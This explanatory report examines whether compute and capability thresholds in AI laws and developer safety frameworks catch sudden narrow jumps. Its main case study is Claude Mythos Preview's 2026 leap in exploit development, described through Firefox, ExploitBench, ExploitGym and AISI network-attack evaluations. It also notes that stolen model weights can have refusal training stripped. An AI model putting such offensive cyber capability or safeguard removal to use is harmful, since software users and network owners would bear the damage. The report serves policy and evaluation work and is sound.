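# Do Compute and General-Capability Thresholds Catch Sudden Jumps in One Narrow Domain?

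## What do the thresholds measure, and what counts as catching a jump?

In AI governance, a threshold separates models that need extra scrutiny from the rest. A developer whose model crosses it takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it better against theft and misuse. Legislators set some thresholds in law, and AI developers set others in their own safety policies. Neither group can examine every model in depth, so both rely on something measurable to pick out the few that could do serious harm.

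A compute threshold, the easiest kind to measure, counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26. A general-capability threshold concerns how able a model is across many fields. The EU Act also has one of these, for "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold therefore rises whenever the leading models improve. A domain threshold covers a single field, such as biology or cyberattack. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, has a "High" level for models that automate "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning software weaknesses that an attacker could use in practice.

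The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also lists thresholds based on risk estimates or specific attack scenarios. It notes that training computation is easy to count, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Risk estimates address the danger directly, but few people can make them reliably. Capability tests fall between the two in convenience and relevance, and the Forum finds them the most common basis for companies' cyber thresholds. It suggests using computation to decide which models to examine, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed.

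The choice of measure matters little when a model's abilities all rise together, but a great deal when the model improves abruptly in one field, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in writing software attacks in spring 2026.

### Training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens that total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than three hundred years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run many thousands of chips side by side.

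There is no agreed way to count training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU Act also counts the compute developers use afterwards to improve the model, including for fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and generating artificial training data. Neither count includes inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer requests. This omission matters because a model can often solve harder problems with more inference, while its training compute stays the same.

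Legislators still have good reasons to like training compute as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A model's average error in predicting data it has not seen also falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases.

Practical skills do not follow such a curve. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, and a software attack, which either works or does not, seems a clear example. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated,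 because better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute about every nine months, so developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of skill. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that should trigger closer examination, and warns against reading it as a measure of danger.

### Capability tests and the promises tied to them

Closer examination means capability evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do. Evaluators may give the model exam questions, ask it to break into a simulated network, or test whether people perform a task better with its help. Experts then have to judge what the results imply outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" here because scores on standard tests do not reliably predict a model's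 usefulness or risk in the real world.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. A model may fail a task when given one plain prompt but complete it when experienced researchers provide suitable software, better instructions and more time. A low score may therefore be due more to poor testing than to the model's limits. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if it repeats solutions from its training data.

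A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. Anthropic issued the first one in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counted eleven other companies that had followed. Anthropic (2026) points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act, all of which now expect leading developers to write and publish such frameworks. The companies still choose most of the content and revise it often; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026.

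Most frameworks grew out of the if-then commitment, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped to develop. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives its form as "if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release or further development. Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where even a determined user would fail to get such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy.

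Nobody can run the decisive experiment, in which volunteers try to build the weapon with a model's help. Testers use easier tasks instead, and reason that a model that fails those would also fail the real one. This is evidence of safety only while models keep failing. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the dangerous level is near. This buffer, or safety margin, is the distance between the level that triggers the safeguards and the dangerous level.

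The formula has been hard to apply in practice. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were far from enough to show that it was high. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would visibly cross. Vague wording adds to the difficulty. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves the label "High" for capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and people can disagree about how large an increase is significant.

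### What makes a jump narrow

A narrow jump is a gain in one domain that puts a model well ahead of that domain's own trend and that is larger than the model's gain in general ability. Both conditions have to hold. Test scores from different fields share no common scale, so the comparison needs a common unit, and time supplies one:

months ahead of trend = (the model's score − the score the trend predicts for that date) ÷ (the trend's usual gain per month)

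Suppose that scores on an index of cyber skill have been rising by 2 points a month, and the trend predicts 60 for June. A model that scores 74 in June is 14 points above the trend, or seven months ahead. If the same model is only one month ahead on an index of general capability, it has made a narrow jump. The lead in cyber skill must be larger than the usual scatter of models around the trend, since some models will always score a little above it.

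A narrow jump differs from fast but steady progress, though the two look similar in headlines. With steady progress, cyber skill on the same invented index would have risen by 48 points in two years, and a June model that scored 60 would be zero months ahead of the trend. Its abilities might be alarming, but anyone with the chart could have planned for them. A narrow jump also differs from a broad advance, in which the model is seven months ahead in cyber and about as far ahead in mathematics, biology and everything else. A general index would show that leap as clearly as a cyber test would. Narrow jumps are awkward for regulators because neither the domain's past nor the model's overall score gives much warning of them.

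Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judges Mythos Preview by how many months ahead of trend it is. That figure is only as good as the tests behind it, and tests on which models already score near the maximum have little room to show a leap. Changing the trend line's starting date can also lengthen or shorten the lead.

### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

The word "cyber" covers skills that need not improve together, such as vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Suppose a hotel's booking program sets aside space for a guest's name of up to forty letters, but the programmer forgot to make it refuse longer names. Somebody who reads the code and spots the missing check has discovered a vulnerability. An overlong name might only crash the program. Exploit development is the further work of turning the known weakness into a working attack, for instance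 one that makes the hotel's computer carry out an intruder's commands.

Epoch AI notes that a successful attack needs both skills. Defenders can also use both. Discovery shows them what to repair, and a working exploit proves that a suspected weakness is real, so they don't spend time on false alarms.

Thresholds often combine discovering vulnerabilities with exploiting them, so whether they cover a jump in only one of these skills can depend on an "and" or an "or". *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed a domain threshold, or tripwire, for models that dramatically speed up the "discovery and/or exploitation" of valuable new vulnerabilities. Amazon's framework describes a model that helps a moderately skilled person discover such vulnerabilities and also automates their exploitation. Karnofsky's wording plainly covers a model that leaps ahead in exploit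 development but finds vulnerabilities no better than its predecessors did. Amazon's covers that model only if its predecessors were already good enough at discovery, which a company eager to launch could dispute.

### Four questions to put to any threshold

A threshold catches a narrow jump only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- **Scope:** Does the rule apply to the model at all?
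- **Measurement:** Does the quantity it measures register the jump?
- **Timing:** Does it do so before harm is possible?
- **Obligation:** Does the result require anyone to act?

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to developers' frameworks, sorts companies' promises along similar lines. It separately codes which risks a company will test for, when it will test and what result counts as crossing a threshold, how it will run the tests, and what action a given result requires. This helps because a strong promise in one category can obscure the lack of any promise in another.

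Smoke alarms illustrate four ways a threshold can fail. Suppose a town requires alarms only in houses above a certain size. If a small house without an alarm burns down, the failure is one of scope. If a large house has the required alarm, but the alarm detects heat and the fire smoulders for hours without producing much, the failure is one of measurement. A third house has a smoke detector, but it is in the attic and sounds only after the stairs are impassable. In a fourth, the alarm rings within a minute, but in an office where nobody is responsible for answering it. The last three houses would be counted as protected in a survey of the town because they all have alarms.

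AI thresholds can fail in the same places. A model's training compute might already be ten times the legal threshold when its developer uses a little more to train it to write exploits, and that skill jumps. The model was in scope all along, but its measured compute barely changes. It would be unfair to fault a law for this if it uses compute only as a filter and requires a cyber test for every model above the threshold. The filter and the test then have to be judged together, and they catch the jump if the test detects it.

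Harm can become possible before a model goes on sale. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who obtains that file can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. An evaluation in the week before launch may therefore be too late if a thief could have copied the file a month earlier.

Whether a test result obliges a company to act depends on what the document says must follow from that result. In 2024 OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year named critical capability levels. But Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment paper that it let the company decide case by case which safeguards a model at a given level would need.

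## How often does AI ability in one domain jump ahead of its trend?

Nobody has counted narrow jumps across all the skills of AI models. The closest thing to a base rate comes from older technologies, which have longer records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and co-authors last revised substantially in 2020, looks for abrupt progress in areas such as ship size, explosives and the speed of transatlantic messages.

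AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early a result arrived. In its worked example, a technology had been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, but now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. This measure is like months ahead of trend, but on a far coarser scale. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It also calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out, which the researchers judged case by case.

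Of the 38 trends examined, 20 contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 contained one equal to more than a century. Many of these jumps are doubtful because the earlier record is patchy. Only 14 were both large and robust. They occurred in 12 trends and came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

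These figures overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain a jump. They call the result a loose upper bound. Even in this selection, only about 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust jumps. But a low rate per trend is not very reassuring for a regulator who has to watch dozens of skills at once, because a jump in any one of them could cause trouble.

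Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 jumped by more than ten years at least once. Of the six that tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could process in a day, only two jumped, and AI Impacts' tally lists no large jumps among them. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because engineers can push one feature to an extreme if they neglect the rest. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War. It fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. If AI behaves similarly, scores for single skills should jump more often than broad measures of ability.

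The AI trends in the collection contained no jumps of more than ten years. This was true of the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, and of the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, even in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet showed that deep learning could beat older methods. But ten years is a very high bar in such a young field. It would exclude a system that arrived eight years early, which is roughly how early one AI system arrived in 2020.

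### Protein structure prediction, 2018 to 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment is slow, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested their methods every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to find, or have found but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results.

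The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a prediction gets right. A random guess scores about 20, a prediction with the right overall shape scores about 50, and a prediction must also get the small details right to score above 90.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, drew a trend line through the scores of the best predictions in each contest. In 2018, when DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold system, the line for the hardest proteins rose above 60, which the organisers considered a major advance. In 2020 it reached about 85, mostly because of AlphaFold 2, whose predictions were about as accurate as experimental results for roughly two-thirds of all targets. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, AlphaFold 2's median score was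 92.4, and it usually scored above 80 on the hardest proteins, where the next-best predictions scored below 60. One assessor, who did not yet know which group had made the predictions, said that the group had either come close to solving the problem or cheated.

The size of AlphaFold 2's lead depends on what the earlier trend predicted. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds such systems, had followed that trend closely. He recalled in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that after the 2018 contest he expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. By that forecast, AlphaFold 2 was about eight years, or nearly 100 months, ahead of trend.

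One expert's forecast is a weak baseline, and AlQuraishi had not published the part about the late 2020s. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, his post on the 2018 contest, he had also warned that his estimate of the usual pace rested on a few contests, and that the difficulty of the proteins varied between them. The other competitors' results are a useful check. AlQuraishi had expected the typical error in the position of the protein's backbone to fall to 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) by 2022. In 2020, the second-best group was roughly on course for that, while AlphaFold 2 had already reached 1.6. So the jump came from one system, while the rest of the field stayed on its trend or somewhat ahead of it.

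The jump was also narrow. AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures, so it had no general ability that could have risen at the same time. Even within structural biology, the jump was limited to single proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only small progress that year in predicting how several proteins fit together. An index that averaged many biological tasks would have understated this major advance.

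AlphaFold 2 needed little compute by the standards of large language models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts its training at fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. VentureBeat's *DeepMind claims its AI can predict how proteins will fold* reported that DeepMind used 128 of Google's specialised AI chips for a few weeks. At Google's cloud prices at the time, those chips cost about $690,000 a week. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, and AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below that too.

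AlphaFold 2 benefited science, but small specialised models can also have dangerous uses. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues, who worked on drug discovery, described telling their software to look for poisons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software listed 40,000 candidate substances, including some known chemical weapons, in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. Nobody made the substances. The study is relevant to the scope of compute thresholds, because a threshold low enough to cover such software would also cover a great many ordinary laboratories. It is not evidence of a jump, since Urbina said the work resembled what the company already did commercially.

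Small models are also becoming more capable. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined the test results of more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size a model needed to average 35 percent across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Size is not the same as training compute, and Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The decline was fairly steady, so it is a trend rather than a jump, but it makes a future jump more likely to occur in a model that no compute threshold covers.

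### Do skills really appear suddenly as models grow?

AlphaFold 2's leap came from a new design, but a skill might also appear abruptly when a developer trains a larger model of a familiar kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of such an ability, scores stay close to random guessing as training compute increases, then climb steeply past some point. Extending the flat part of the line would not have predicted the climb.

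"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives many examples of such jumps, including GPT-3's arithmetic. On a test of 57 school and professional subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. GPT-3 also failed Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is used, and its developers suspected a flaw in the basic design. Google's PaLM later passed with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and no major change to that design, which showed that more scale was enough.

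These abilities appeared at very different amounts of compute. Having a model write out its working began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 30,000 times less than PaLM needed for Word in Context. Wei and colleagues added that the amount of compute at which a given ability appears can change, for instance when developers use better data. These results don't help legislators choose a single compute figure to mark the arrival of dangerous skills.

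Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring had produced the jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose that larger models get each token right a little more often, and that an answer counts only if every token in it is correct. Then:

chance of a correct answer ≈ (chance that each token is correct)^(number of tokens)

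The chance that a model gets every token of a long answer right stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. If testers count how many tokens are wrong, the same answers show steady improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead. When they kept the strict scoring but set many more questions, even the small models showed some skill. Those models had looked incapable partly because the original tests had too few questions for rare successes to show up. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also created apparent jumps in image-processing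 networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answers rose well before their scores did. But they thought strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

Later work gives some support to both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that abilities appear once a model's average prediction error in pre-training falls below a threshold, even under graded scoring. It also questions one of the graded scores in the Schaeffer study, the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to each option. A model can improve its Brier score considerably by learning how often each option tends to be right,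 even if it ignores the questions. So although a harsh score can make gradual progress look sudden, a smooth curve can also hide the point at which a model starts to understand the task.

Other studies found jumps that remained under a different scoring method. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face) and translation between French and English. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models trained to add numbers. Instead of marking answers pass or fail, it used a continuous measure, the model's error on the worst token of each answer. The models still fell into two groups, so strict marking alone could not have caused the split. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, had concluded that scoring methods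 explain some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still cannot say which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how the model works.

The dispute does not apply to AlphaFold 2, whose score already gave credit for partly correct predictions. For other skills, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends that before declaring a jump, testers use a graded score where they can, report results on easy and hard questions separately, and look for signals inside the model that change before its test results do. These checks help explain how models learn, but a regulator still needs the all-or-nothing result for tasks such as software attacks.

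### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 30 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.90^30, or about 4 percent. At 97 percent per step, that probability rises to 0.97^30, or about 40 percent. This is the formula from Schaeffer and colleagues, with steps in place of tokens.

| Success per step | Average failures if all 30 steps are tried | Chance that all 30 succeed |
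|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 94% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 97% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

The middle and last columns describe the same model. The middle column corresponds to counting wrong tokens, and it falls steadily. The last column corresponds to marking the whole answer right or wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats each token's success as independent of the others, which is not strictly true. It is not strictly true of the steps of an attack either. A model that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than the table shows. Attackers may also get more than one try. If failures have no consequences and go unnoticed, an attacker with a 4 percent chance per attempt succeeds after about 24 attempts on average, so the danger begins while the success rate is still low. At 40 percent, the average is two or three attempts. That improvement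 matters most against a target that would notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and one hard step can make most attacks fail. If a model succeeds 99 percent of the time on 29 of an attack's 30 steps and 4 percent of the time on the other, it completes about 3 percent of its attacks. If a later model succeeds 90 percent of the time on the hard step, it completes about 67 percent. The average success rate per step rises only from 96 to 99 percent, so a test that reported the average would show a minor improvement.

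Some of the historical jumps happened in much the same way. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes flew faster and further each year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing speed until 1919, when a plane crossed non-stop at about four times the speed of the best liners.

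The same thing happened with missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean. The first one that could do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace argues that people who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this. They would have needed to track rocket speed as well as the Atlantic record, and to know what speed the crossing required.

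AI evaluators often don't know which step is holding a model back, and a short test may miss a low success rate. If a model completes 4 percent of attacks and a tester runs 20 attempts, there is a 44 percent chance that all of them fail, and the tester may then record the skill as absent.

Whether a model counts as ahead of trend can depend on the score used. Suppose success per step rises by one percentage point a month, from 83 to 90 percent over seven months and then to 97 percent over the next seven. By that score, the final model is exactly on trend. But success on the whole attack rose from 0.4 to 4 percent in the first seven months, or just over half a point a month. Extending that line predicts 8 percent for the final model. The actual figure is 40 percent, which puts the model almost five years ahead of trend.

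A forecaster could avoid this surprise by assuming that success on the whole attack would keep multiplying at the same rate, which predicts 48 percent, fairly close to the actual result. But this requires a reliable estimate of the starting rate, and getting one takes many attempts, because at 0.4 percent a model succeeds only about once in 270.

The same arithmetic means that ordinary progress can use up a safety margin quickly. If a company sets its alarm at 4 percent of attacks completed and considers 40 percent dangerous, the second figure is ten times the first, but in this example ordinary progress closes the gap in seven months. A threshold has to give enough warning of sudden gains in what a skill makes possible, which can happen even when the skill itself improves smoothly.

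## How large was the 2026 jump in exploit development?

AI models suddenly got better at developing exploits in spring 2026. In March, Anthropic described its leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. On April 7, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at both.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in version 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic asked each model to turn these vulnerabilities into working attacks on version 147. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

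Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the test set-up. The testers supplied 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered. They ran the model five times per category, 250 times in all, and told it each time to start from that category. To earn full marks, it had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which the program should never allow. If the 181 successes came from these 250 runs, Mythos Preview succeeded 72 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 succeeded at most about 1 percent of the time.

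The test targeted only the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, without the sandbox that normally keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful runs relied on the same two vulnerabilities, whichever category they started from. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The main gain was therefore in reliability, which matters a great deal because an attacker usually needs only one way in.

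An older and weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better once the two most promising vulnerabilities were removed from the test. Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised them as promising, failed to exploit them, and neglected easier options. A low score on such a test can therefore depend on which tasks the testers include.

Mythos Preview's success might partly reflect memorized exploits. When Carlini and colleagues tested it on known Linux vulnerabilities, it occasionally referred to published instructions for exploiting them. Anthropic later avoided this problem by testing models on Firefox and Windows vulnerabilities that became public only after the models' training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview turned such vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, which leaves users much less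 time to install a patch.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. The programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million of free usage, and its participants included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, because it had already vetted the partners and defensive work often looks like an attack.

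Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software before similar models became widely available. But the restriction also meant that few outsiders could test the model, so most of the early evidence came from Anthropic itself. Some critics accused the company of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe.

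### Tests that ran out of room

Part of the disagreement came from saturated benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and it is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. If two people get full marks on a primary-school arithmetic test, the result does not show which of them is a mathematician.

By April, Mythos Preview was scoring high on several of the usual cyber benchmarks. Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 hacking-competition challenges ten times each, and the model solved all 35 every time. It scored 83 percent on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions.

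There may be less room for improvement than there seems, because a benchmark with faulty tasks can be saturated below 100 percent. Epoch AI found about 5 percent of CyberGym's descriptions too vague, and suspects that the real ceiling is below the 95 percent this implies. The instructions don't make clear that a crash counts only if the described vulnerability causes it. If any vulnerability is allowed, leading models can crash the program more than 95 percent of the time.

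*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) acknowledges that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Two harder ones appeared within weeks. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It gives credit for 16 separate abilities on the way to full control of the program. ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, covers 898 repaired vulnerabilities in a wider range of software and normally allows a model two hours for each.

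| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: vulnerabilities reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploits, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

Mythos Preview showed a respectable improvement on CyberGym, but on ExploitGym it succeeded more than ten times as often as Opus 4.6. Saturation explains part of the difference between these gains, but the benchmarks also test different things. A model can pass a CyberGym task by making a program crash, which earlier models could already do quite well. The other three tests require the model to turn the crash into control of the program, and earlier models nearly always failed at that stage.

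The two new benchmarks also make the case less dependent on Anthropic's own claims. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and the records of each run. No other model that Cheng and colleagues tested gained full control. One model on the public leaderboard did so for two of the 41 vulnerabilities, using its own special software.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had already scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August. Astra also did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests outside cybersecurity are also quickly becoming too easy. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in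 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warns that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months".

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI tried to measure the size of the jump in a study published on June 11, 2026. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index that places models on a common scale even if they took different tests. The leading models' scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Epoch measured how far above that line each new model scored.

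Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On the old trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November, so defenders lost about seven months in which they might have prepared. The estimate is uncertain enough that Mythos Preview may have been only 3 months ahead, the same as the central estimate for GPT-5.5, or more than a year ahead.

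Much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, two simulated networks built by the UK government, and SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on programs that manage cryptocurrency. The SCONE-bench figure is the least reliable. Epoch gave Mythos Preview 100 percent because Anthropic wrote that it exploited every vulnerability tested, but that test used a new set of 12 programs, not the 405 in the original benchmark. For ExploitGym, Epoch had to estimate what share of the tasks could be solved. It assumed 65 percent and found that any figure of at least 50 percent gave similar results.

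Epoch also explained why careful observers had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some outside testers had received an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from partway through its development, with cyber skills very close to those of GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. These observers had either compared GPT-5.5 with the early version or used saturated benchmarks on which even the stronger version could not score much higher.

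The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks it had built. One network, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later matched that figure. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the early version had failed every time. A regulator who tested only the early version would have underestimated the model that partners were using.

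The test networks are easier to attack than most real ones because they have no staff watching for intruders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but could not tell how it would do against well-defended ones.

### Did Mythos Preview also find more vulnerabilities?

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, because it found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. Vulnerabilities take time to reach the public record, so Epoch expected the count to keep growing.

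But spending on the search for bugs rose at the same time, so an older model with a similar budget might have produced a spike too. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs found a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and produced several dozen other findings. At that price, $100 million would pay for 5,000 such searches.

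Older models could also find vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. AISLE's claim is weaker evidence, because recognising a vulnerability is easier than finding one in a large program.

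The most sceptical report came from the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl's code and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was any better at finding problems than earlier AI tools. But curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and several AI scanners had already searched it. It may have had few vulnerabilities left to find, so the result is weak evidence about the model's ability.

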